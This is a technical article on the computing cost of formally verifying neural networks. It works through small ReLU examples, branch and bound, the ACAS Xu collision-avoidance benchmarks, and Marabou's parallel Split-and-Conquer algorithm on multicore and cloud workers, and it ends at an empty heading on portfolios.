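# The computing cost of neural network verification: parallel search, GPUs and re-verification after updates

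## What a neural network verifier computes and where its time goes

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required for every input in a stated set, or to find an input on which it fails. Testing gives no such proof, because it covers only the inputs that someone ran. Most of the networks are image classifiers, controllers and decision aids for vehicles and aircraft, and are small by current standards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 round of the field's annual competition included 3,618 questions about 553 networks, which ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

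A verifier can take seconds or days to answer a question, depending on the question. A proof covers only the exact weights that the verifier checked, so it formally lapses if the owner retrains or fine-tunes the network, even slightly. The methods for reducing computing time all act on a handful of quantities, which a network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate.

### Queries, answers and guarantees

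A verification query has three parts: a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the outputs must have. Solvers look for a violation of the property. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) define a query by a region of inputs and a region of undesired outputs, and the verifier searches for an allowed input whose output falls in the undesired region. If it finds such an input, called a counterexample, the answer is "property violated", which solvers print as SAT (satisfiable). If none exists, the answer is "property holds", or UNSAT (unsatisfiable).

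The property that researchers study most is local robustness. König (2025), in *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, writes it as

∀x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε ⟹ f(x) = f(x0)

Here x0 is one particular input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and ε is the largest permitted change. Distance is usually measured with the maximum norm, which lets every pixel change by up to ε independently of the others, so the allowed inputs form a box around x0. The property holds if the network gives every point in the box the same label as x0. Verifiers work with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust at x0 exactly when the smallest margin in the box is above zero, so the verifier's task is to bound the margin over the box.

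König describes verification algorithms by their soundness, completeness and the amount of computation they need. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not. A complete verifier always reaches a definite result if given enough time, whereas an incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown". Complete verification is computationally demanding because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and in practice even complete verifiers abandon a query when it reaches a time limit.

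Even when a verification algorithm is sound, a program that implements it can give wrong answers. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the verifier NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. These counts do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors directly, using queries whose answers they could derive on paper. Several verifiers reported violations of properties that hold, for instance when ε was 0.999 times the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. Numerical tolerances explain many of these cases. A separate set of queries, all with violated properties, exposed a bug that led a popular verifier to report false proofs. The verifier's developers have since fixed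 the bug.

### Bounding a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives y1 = x1 + x2 and the second receives y2 = x1 − x2. Each applies ReLU, the function that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and the output is the sum:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The property to verify is f ≤ 2.5, and it holds. If both neurons pass their values on, f equals 2·x1. If only the first does, f equals x1 + x2, and if only the second does, f equals x1 − x2. None of these exceeds 2, which f reaches at x1 = x2 = 1.

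Checking the cases by hand works for two neurons. For larger networks, verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values in turn, starting from the limits on the input.

Interval arithmetic is the form that needs the least computation. It finds the upper limit of a weighted sum by taking the upper limit of every term with a positive weight and the lower limit of every term with a negative weight, and it does the reverse for the lower limit. Both y1 and y2 then lie between −2 and 2, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and f is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove f ≤ 2.5. The output could be 4 only if y1 and y2 were both 2, which would require x2 to be 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic does not track that link between the neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism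 and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same weights to illustrate this loss of precision. The sum y1 + y2 equals 2·x1, so it stays between −2 and 2, yet interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. The error grows quickly with depth.

A tighter bound keeps each neuron as an expression in the inputs. The obstacle is the bend in the ReLU function, and here Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases by the limits l and u on the value that a neuron receives. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active throughout and simply passes its value on. If u is at most 0, it is inactive throughout and outputs zero. Neurons of either kind are stable, and a linear formula describes them exactly. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning that its phase is undecided, and the verifier replaces the bend with a straight line that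 lies on or above it:

ReLU(y) ≤ u·(y − l) / (u − l)

Both neurons of the small network are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is ReLU(y) ≤ 0.5y + 1. Adding the two lines gives

f ≤ (0.5·y1 + 1) + (0.5·y2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The input x2 has cancelled out, and the bound has dropped from 4 to 3. CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, works this way in networks of any depth. It carries linear bounds backwards from the output, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

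A bound of 3 is still not enough. The line is furthest from ReLU at y = 0, where ReLU is 0 and the line is at 1. No other line would help, because this one is already the tightest for a single neuron with these limits. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that every convex approximation that considers neurons one at a time is limited in this way. Their own verifier adds constraints on groups of neurons. An exact joint description of the two neurons would lower the bound here to 2, but such constraints take more computation. An incomplete verifier that uses only the straight lines returns "unknown".

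### Splitting the query

A complete verifier continues with branch and bound. The pseudocode in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) loops over a list of open subproblems. Each iteration takes one from the list, splits it, bounds the parts, discards those that the bounds settle and puts the rest back. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that earlier verification methods are special cases of branch and bound. In ReLU networks, the usual split creates one subproblem for the inactive phase of an unstable neuron and another for its active phase.

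| Node | Phases fixed | Upper bound on f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on the first neuron |
| A | first inactive | 0.5·y2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| B | first active | y1 + 0.5·y2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on the second neuron |
| B1 | first active, second inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | proved |
| B2 | both active | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | proved |

Three of the tree's five nodes (A, B1 and B2) are leaves. Every allowed input belongs to at least one leaf, so the three proofs together establish the property for the whole query.

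Node B shows that a split can fail to improve the bound. The first neuron now has an exact formula, y1, but the bound is still 3. This bound is the maximum of 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, reached at x1 = x2 = 1. At that point y1 is 2, where the first neuron's line was already exact, and y2 is 0, where the second neuron's line is off by 1. Only a split on the second neuron removes this error. At node A, the bound is good enough to cover both phases of the second neuron, so the verifier never has to separate them.

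In the worst case, the search continues until every unstable neuron has a fixed phase. The network is then linear within each leaf, so a verifier that also enforces the split conditions obtains exact bounds. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks.

The order of the splits makes no difference here, because the two neurons are mirror images. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives a two-neuron example where the order matters. The first neuron receives 2·x1 and the second x1 − x2, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The output is −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the verifier searches for an output of −0.5 or less. If the first neuron is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so the second neuron is inactive too. The output is then 0, and the verifier can discard that half of the query immediately. If the verifier splits on the second neuron first, the first neuron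 can still be in either phase in the half where the second is inactive (x1 ≤ x2).

A verifier can also split the input region. To prove f ≤ 2.5, it can halve the range of x1 and recompute the lines, which gives a bound of about 1.33 for the negative half and 2.67 for the positive half. Splitting the positive half again at x2 = 0 gives two pieces with a bound of exactly 2.5, which is just low enough, so this tree also has five nodes. This example favours input splitting because it has only two inputs. Images have thousands, and Ferrari and colleagues describe input splitting as inefficient for them and ReLU splitting as far more efficient.

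### The cost formula and its four levers

All the work in the example consists of bounding subproblems, five of them. For a large search the same accounting gives a rough formula:

time ≈ (number of subproblems × cost of bounding one) / number bounded at once

The number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, because n unstable neurons have up to 2^n combinations of phases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the worst-case time as 2^n times the time needed to bound one node. This worst-case time halves for each neuron that tighter limits make stable.

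Real searches usually stay far below the worst case. One network measured in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) had 4,804 ReLU neurons. On average, about 121 of them were possibly unstable, meaning that the solver could not prove them stable. That allows about 10^36 combinations, yet the mean solving time was 3.5 seconds. A second network with the same architecture but different training took about a hundred times as long. Solving time correlated much more closely with the number of possibly unstable neurons than with the total number.

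According to the formula, a verifier can save time in four ways. One is to produce fewer subproblems, either by choosing better places to split or by computing tighter bounds that close branches earlier. Zhou and colleagues use the conditions that splits impose to shrink the input region and tighten the bounds inside the network, which in some cases removed 96% of the subproblems.

It can also reduce the time each bound takes. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing all the inner limits can take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for refreshing stored formulas over the smaller input region. For 1,000 subproblems processed one after another, recomputing would take nearly three hours and refreshing would take five minutes.

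The third way to reduce verification time is to work in parallel. Open subproblems do not depend on each other's results, so separate processors can take them, or a GPU can bound many in one batch. The shape of the tree limits the speedup. In the small example, the root must come first, then A and B, then B1 and B2, so the search takes three rounds however many processors are available. Dividing the time by the number of processors is realistic only once there are enough open subproblems to occupy them all.

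The fourth way to reduce a verifier's running time is to reuse earlier work. When a verifier has already answered a similar query about the same network or an earlier version, some of the bounds, splits or discarded combinations from that run may still be valid or at least useful, so the new run need not start the search from scratch.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems but generally take longer to compute. Ferrari and colleagues measured this trade-off on the first 100 test images for one image classifier. Bounding without splitting proved robustness for 30 images in 0.4 seconds on average. Branch and bound with the same simple bounds raised this to 42 images and the average time to 247 seconds. Adding constraints on groups of neurons cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude and raised the number of images proved to 47, but the average time fell only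 to 213 seconds. Each bound took longer to compute, and queries that time out under both settings account for much of such an average.

The 2026 competition gives broader evidence of what splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, a co-author of the competition's results paper, entered SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier that never splits. It searches for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then an optimised version of CROWN. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines GPU-optimised bounds with branch and bound, found 1,182 and proved 1,982. The comparison is not entirely even, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN took part in 24. Still, an attack that needs little computation found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner did, so most of the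 computationally heavy search evidently goes into proving properties that hold.

The size of the tree is hard to predict for a given query. Troxell and colleagues compared five measurable features of a query with the timeouts of five verifiers. One feature is the margin by which the property holds. In the small network, interval arithmetic proves f ≤ 4 and the straight lines prove f ≤ 3, but tighter bounds, down to f ≤ 2, require splitting. Another feature is the relative gap, which is the smallest margin found by sampling minus the margin that interval arithmetic can guarantee, divided by the smallest sampled margin. For f ≤ 2.5, these margins are 0.5 and −1.5, so the relative gap is 2 / 0.5 = 4. Sixteen queries in a benchmark of handwritten digits had relative gaps above 200,000.

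The share of unstable neurons alone did not reliably predict timeouts. It had little effect when the output was sensitive to only a few input directions, and more when the sensitivity was spread over many. The choice of verifier also matters. On 14 queries built around pairs of unstable neurons that are never both inactive, each with a 600-second limit, PyRAT proved all 14, Marabou proved two and nnenum proved none.

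## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: why some queries take seconds and others days

Verification times vary widely even among networks of the same size. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, then explored neural networks as a replacement because they were concerned about memory on certified avionics hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early prototype made up of 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes.

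### The networks and the ten properties

Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns are 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

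Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out a wrong advisory at an untested input. Katz and colleagues therefore formulated ten properties. Four apply to most or all of the networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 171 queries in 2017. The annual verification competition now checks the first four properties on every network, which brings the total to 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries.

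### Ten days of computing in 2017

Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It gives every ReLU neuron two variables, one for the value before the function and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU constraint. The algorithm then repairs violated constraints one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that neuron five times.

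Reluplex can solve a query on a tiny network by repairs alone, without splitting. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that is their sum. The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5, then that neuron's input, then x itself. The second neuron's input is now −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. All constraints hold, so x = 0.5 answers the query.

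The ACAS Xu queries needed many splits. The table shows the time and number of splits per finished query, calculated from the totals that Katz and colleagues report.

| Property | Required behaviour | Result | Time per query | Splits per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict scores below a threshold | holds on 41 networks, unfinished on 4 | 2.7 hours | 37,131 |
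| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | holds on 1 | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 2 | (as above) | violated on 35 | 39 minutes | 8,129 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: no clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 11 minutes | 1,240 |
| 4 | Slower intruder directly ahead, flying away: no clear of conflict | holds on 42 | 5 minutes | 570 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | holds on 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
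| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | unfinished on 1 | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | violated on 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | holds on 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | holds on 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

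Query times differ almost entirely because the number of subproblems differs. Splits per query range from 570 to 548,496, while the time per split stays between about a quarter and half a second. The only exception is the single proof of property 2, which took about 0.005 seconds per split.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. The plan was to retrain the network, which would also invalidate any proofs Reluplex had already produced for it. Katz and colleagues considered the violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

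### Two minutes per query in 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, set a limit of 116 seconds per ACAS Xu query, so that all 186 would fit into six hours. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN (the overall winner), NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved every query, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT solved 185 and CORA 183, but NNV solved only 110.

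The queries that were hardest in 2017 now take seconds. The verifier nnenum proved property 6 in 4.7 seconds, while Reluplex had taken 50 hours. Reluplex never settled property 7, which is violated, and α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample after 6.4 seconds, about six of which were start-up time. Part of this gain comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN on a GPU. Researchers still use the networks to compare verifiers, including the incremental verifiers IVAN and Olive.

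### Why some queries must be hard

Faster verifiers have not removed the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on every query could be used to solve every problem in the class NP quickly, and no one knows an algorithm that can do that. The verification problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. To show that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, they translated 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

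In the translation, each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If x is an input, 1 − x is its negation. For a clause with conditions q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU neuron is enough:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result is 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 if at least one is true. Another neuron adds the results of all n clauses. The sum is n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause, so a verifier that searches for an output of n solves the logic problem.

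Each input must also be 0 or 1, but a verification query allows every value in between. Requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be at most 0 rules out those values, because the expression is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive between them. Katz and colleagues instead require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a tiny ε. As printed, this condition excludes nothing, because the expression is in that range for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5, for example, it is 0. Their conclusion still holds, because the first expression can be used instead.

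The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark is built this way. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with 2 to 100 variables and turned each into a network with a single hidden layer. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark also tests verifiers for errors. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 queries. PyRAT found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula but found a proof for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. SobolBox, which does not guarantee soundness, gave 33 wrong answers.

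The ACAS Xu queries require far less work than the worst case, which is what NP-completeness concerns. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of phases, but even property 6 took only about half a million splits. Katz and colleagues observed that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, tighter bounds often fixed the phases of all the others.

### What makes one query harder than another

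The number of unstable neurons depends partly on how much of the input space a query covers. Properties 3 and 4 place the intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, and verifying them took minutes. Property 7 allows distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every angle and a wide range of speeds, and its verification did not finish. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, which isolates the effect of region size because only the radius changes. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (four hours) at 0.1. But region size does not explain all the differences in running time. Property 5 confines the intruder to between 250 and 400 feet and a narrow range of angles, yet took about 29 times as long as an average query for property 3.

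Queries on different regions or networks differ in several ways at once. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, allows a more controlled comparison. It rewrites the network in an existing query so that stable neurons become unstable, while the network still computes the same function. The property and the allowed inputs also stay the same, so the correct answer cannot change.

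A simple identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. Suppose a neuron receives a value z that always lies between 1 and 3. It is active throughout, so a verifier can describe it exactly. But z is also equal to

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

and both neurons in this expression are unstable, because z − 2 and 2 − z range from −1 to 1. A verifier that treats them separately has to approximate two bends that cancel each other out, and it may have to split on them.

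Li and Nguyen built a competition benchmark from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers. They included both the original queries and rewritten versions, and tripled the time limit for the rewritten ones. In the 2025 round, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the benchmark, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. nnenum had solved every query in the ACAS Xu benchmark, so its low share here may partly reflect the image classifiers. The figures pool original and rewritten queries, so they don't show how much rewriting slows verification. Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark again in 2026, explaining that many older queries have become too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart.

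Training also affects how many neurons are unstable. Two networks in the previous section had the same architecture but different training, and their solving times differed about a hundredfold. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) makes stability an explicit goal of training. It argues that a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, 100 of which need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLU neurons that all need splitting. It defines stability by the values a neuron can actually take over all allowed inputs, which are difficult to compute.

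A small margin also makes proofs harder, as in the two-neuron example of the previous section. In the ACAS Xu robustness tests, Reluplex found a counterexample for one input at a radius of 0.05, so the property is close to failing at 0.025. The proof at 0.025 took 609 seconds, compared with 53, 57 and 221 seconds for three inputs that remained robust at 0.05 and beyond. Four inputs are weak evidence, but the mechanism is clear. When the true maximum is close to the threshold, the verifier needs tighter bounds to prove the property.

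If a property is violated, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover the whole region. Stopping there saves time only if the verifier finds the counterexample early. In 2025, NeuralSAT returned most ACAS Xu counterexamples after about 6 seconds, roughly its start-up time, and most proofs after 18 to 20 seconds. But five violated queries took 66 to 114 seconds, far longer than a typical proof.

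Whether splitting the input region is practical depends on the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 2^5 = 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit would produce 2^784. Even with five inputs, the choice of which range to halve matters. Earlier tools estimated how strongly each input could affect the output, multiplied this by the width of the input's range, and split where the product was greatest. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) object in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that this estimate can be very loose or apply only in a tiny part of the box. Their method calculates how fast the limits on the unstable neurons would change as one side of the box moved. These rates, called shadow prices in economics, come from quantities that a linear-programming solver produces anyway. On ACAS Xu,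 the method considerably reduced both the number of splits and the computing time.

Other results from the 2025 competition also suggest that the number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. The networks in the TLL Verify Bench benchmark have two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, and five verifiers solved all of the queries. The image classifiers in the CIFAR-100 benchmark have at most 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the queries. The comparison is rough, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out queries that simple bound propagation could prove.

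### Timeouts and misleading averages

The 166 queries that Reluplex finished in 2017 took about ten days in total, or 88 minutes on average, but few took close to the average. Half of them concerned properties 3 and 4. These averaged 8 minutes each and used less than 5% of the total time, while the five finished queries for properties 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 used 41%. Making the queries for properties 3 and 4 ten times as fast would therefore reduce the total time by less than 5%.

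The average is also too low because it leaves out the five unfinished queries. Statisticians call their running times censored, because they are known only to exceed the time limit. If each unfinished query had taken as long as property 6, the average over all 171 queries would have been 2.9 hours.

In his thesis at Leiden University, König found the same problem with verifiers based on mixed integer programming. These verifiers represent each unstable neuron with a variable that is 0 if the neuron is inactive and 1 if it is active, then pass the whole problem to a commercial solver. Some queries took several thousand seconds of processor time, and a sizeable fraction remained unsolved after 38,400 seconds, or nearly 11 hours. König scores such failures with PAR10, which counts each timeout as ten times the limit, so a single timeout here adds 384,000 seconds to the total. PAR10 prevents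 a verifier from looking fast because it gives up on difficult queries, but the average depends heavily on the chosen penalty.

König also measures processor time summed over all cores, rather than elapsed time. Using more cores can shorten the wait but increase the total computation, and cloud providers charge more for machines with more cores.

### Choosing a verifier and stopping early

The difficulty of a query also depends on the verifier. For one ACAS Xu query in 2025, nnenum found a counterexample in 1.2 seconds, NeuralSAT took 114 seconds and PyRAT timed out. For another query, nnenum took 62 seconds to complete a proof that took α,β-CROWN 8 seconds.

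König measured such differences on a larger scale, with eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers, using about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. On 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for handwritten digits, at least one of five CPU verifiers solved 1,913, but all five solved only 42. With three GPU verifiers, at least one solved 2,308 and all three solved 948. A ranking by total score does not show these differences, because a verifier with a low total may be the only one that solves certain queries.

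Settings within a single verifier matter just as much. König found that one configuration of the mixed integer solver could be 500 times as fast as the default on one query and then time out on another that the default solved. He therefore built small portfolios of complementary configurations, which run in parallel on the same query until one returns an answer. On ACAS Xu, this reduced the average processor time of the verifier Venus by a factor of 2.97. On a digit classifier designed for robustness, it reduced the average by a factor of 4.7 for the verifier MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, but these averages exclude queries that none of the baseline approaches could solve. Timeouts on that classifier fell by factors of only 1.42 and 1.6. Building a portfolio took 192 hours of configuration runs plus validation, so the method saves time overall only when there are many similar queries.

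An alternative is to predict running times. A statistical model can learn from features of past queries which configuration is likely to be fastest on a new one, so only that one has to run. König preferred parallel runs because prediction needs a lot of training data and a wrongly chosen configuration can be slow.

A prediction could also be used to stop a run that is unlikely to finish. Stopping early cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier returns "unknown". It could save a lot of computation, since every query that reached the time limit in König's experiments used nearly 11 hours of processor time without an answer. The risk is stopping a run that was about to succeed. Under the crudest stopping rule, a fixed time limit, NeuralSAT would have missed several answers on ACAS Xu in the 2025 competition if the limit had been 60 seconds, including a counterexample that it found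 after 114 seconds.

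## Marabou: dividing one query among many processors

When a query reaches its time limit, a verifier can split it into parts and hand them to several processors. Marabou, an open-source successor to Reluplex, does this with an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer, which Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) describe and test in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. The idea comes from cube-and-conquer, a method for very hard problems in propositional logic.

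### The Split-and-Conquer algorithm

The algorithm keeps a queue of parts, each with its own time limit:

1. Marabou splits the query into as many parts as there are processors and puts them in the queue.
2. An idle worker takes the next part and runs the ordinary solver on it.
3. If the worker finds a counterexample, the property is violated and all workers stop.
4. If the worker proves its part, it takes another one from the queue.
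5. If the time limit runs out first, the worker splits the part into four and puts these in the queue with a limit 1.5 times as long.
6. When no parts are left, the property holds.

Wu and colleagues set the first time limit to 0.1 seconds per neuron, which gives 30 seconds for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. A part that exceeds this limit becomes four parts with 45 seconds each, and any of those that run out of time become four parts with 67.5 seconds each. The final answer is as reliable as the underlying solver, provided the parts together cover the whole query.

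A run that reaches its time limit produces no result, so its time is lost. If the property holds and the initial split produces at least four parts, fewer than a quarter of the runs can time out. This is because every timeout creates four further runs, so t timeouts imply more than 4t runs in total. The fraction of time lost can be much larger. If a part times out after 30 seconds and its four successors take one second each, the timeout is only one of five runs but takes 30 of the 34 seconds.

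### Splitting by input range or by neuron phase

Marabou can split a query by input range (input splitting) or by neuron phase (neuron splitting), the two kinds of split described in the first section. A simple rule for input splitting is to halve the widest range.

Input splitting settles a neuron only indirectly, when the smaller input range tightens the neuron's limits enough. In an image with hundreds of pixels, halving one pixel's range settles hardly any neurons. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of the verifier, which by default uses input splitting only for networks with at most ten inputs.

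For neuron splitting, the verifier has to choose a neuron, and the balance between the two parts matters. Wu and colleagues give the example of one split whose parts take 10 and 300 seconds and another whose parts take 150 and 160 seconds. Both add up to 310 seconds of work, but two processors finish after 300 seconds in one case and 160 in the other. To find balanced splits without solving the parts, Marabou computes each neuron's polarity from the limits l and u on the value it receives:

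polarity = (l + u) / (u − l)

The polarity of an unstable neuron lies between −1 and 1. Limits of −2 and 2 give a polarity of 0, while limits of −1 and 9 give 0.8. In the second example, the inactive phase covers only the range from −1 to 0, so that part is probably much easier than the other. Marabou considers the first 5% of the undecided neurons, because early neurons influence more of the network, and picks the one with polarity closest to 0.

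Polarity is only a rough guide because it depends only on a neuron's own limits, not on how its phase affects the other neurons. In Swisa and Katz's two-neuron example, the limits are −2 and 2 for the first neuron and −2 and 1 for the second, which gives polarities of 0 and −1/3. The rule therefore picks the first neuron, which is the better choice, but the two parts are still far from balanced because the verifier can discard one of them immediately.

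Marabou also uses polarity to decide which phase to examine first. It starts with the phase that has the wider range, where a counterexample is more likely.

### Fixing neuron phases before the search

Neurons with very uneven phases make poor splits, but Marabou can often fix their phase in advance. For a neuron with limits of −1 and 9, for example, it assumes the inactive phase and gives the solver two seconds to show that this phase contains no counterexample. If the solver succeeds, any counterexample must lie in the active phase, so Marabou fixes the neuron as active for the rest of the search. It repeats this for all undecided neurons until a complete pass fixes no more. Wu and colleagues call this iterative propagation. It is easy to run in parallel because each attempt is a separate small problem.

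On easy queries, the preprocessing takes more time than it saves. For the 42 networks on which ACAS Xu property 4 holds, it raised the total time from 1,609 to 3,159 seconds. Over all benchmarks, the configuration with preprocessing overtook the same one without it only after about 500 seconds. In a separate test with 32 cores and 120 queries, allowing more time per neuron fixed more phases, but the total time stopped falling beyond eight seconds per neuron.

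### Results with eight cores

Wu and colleagues compared sequential Marabou on one core with several parallel configurations on eight cores, with a limit of one hour per query. Besides ACAS Xu, they used the TinyTaxiNet networks, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and the MNIST networks, which classify images of handwritten digits. The table shows how many queries each configuration solved.

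| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | One core | Eight cores, input splitting | Eight cores, neuron splitting | Eight cores, all techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 141 | 175 | 170 | 176 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 175 | 144 | 181 | 184 |
| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 151 | 97 | 203 | 214 |
| Total | | 680 | 467 | 416 | 554 | 574 |

The last column uses the polarity-based search order and the preprocessing, together with input splitting for ACAS Xu and neuron splitting for the image networks. On the image networks, eight cores with input splitting solved 241 queries, fewer than the 326 that a single core solved without partitioning. A bad partition can therefore outweigh the benefit of seven extra cores.

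Running times can be compared only where both configurations solved the same queries. For the 42 proofs of ACAS Xu property 3, input splitting on eight cores reduced the total time from 18,254 to 4,900 seconds, a speedup of 3.7; for property 4, the speedup was 4.6. The parallel run for property 3 reserved eight cores for 4,900 seconds, or 39,200 core-seconds, more than twice what the sequential run used.

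Improving the solver itself can save more time than adding processors. Neurify, a different verifier that also ran on eight cores, completed the same 42 proofs in 742 seconds. Wu and colleagues later compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one core for each. The newer version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263 of those.

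### Up to 1,000 cloud workers

To test the algorithm beyond a single machine, Wu and colleagues ran it on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that starts many short-lived programs on demand. Each program, or worker, took one part of the query and returned either an answer or a list of smaller parts. They chose five of the hardest ACAS Xu proofs that Marabou could complete within two hours on four cores, and varied the number of workers from 4 to 1,000. The initial time limit was five seconds. The number of new parts created after a timeout increased from 4 with 4 workers to 16 with 1,000.

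The average running time fell at a steady rate up to more than a hundred workers, then levelled off at a few minutes. The cloud version was about as fast as the single-machine version with the same number of workers, so distributing the work added little overhead. The experiment covered only five queries, all using input splitting and all about properties that hold. Wu and colleagues left neuron splitting with large numbers of workers to future work, so the result does not carry over to image networks.

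### Portfolios: the same query on every processor

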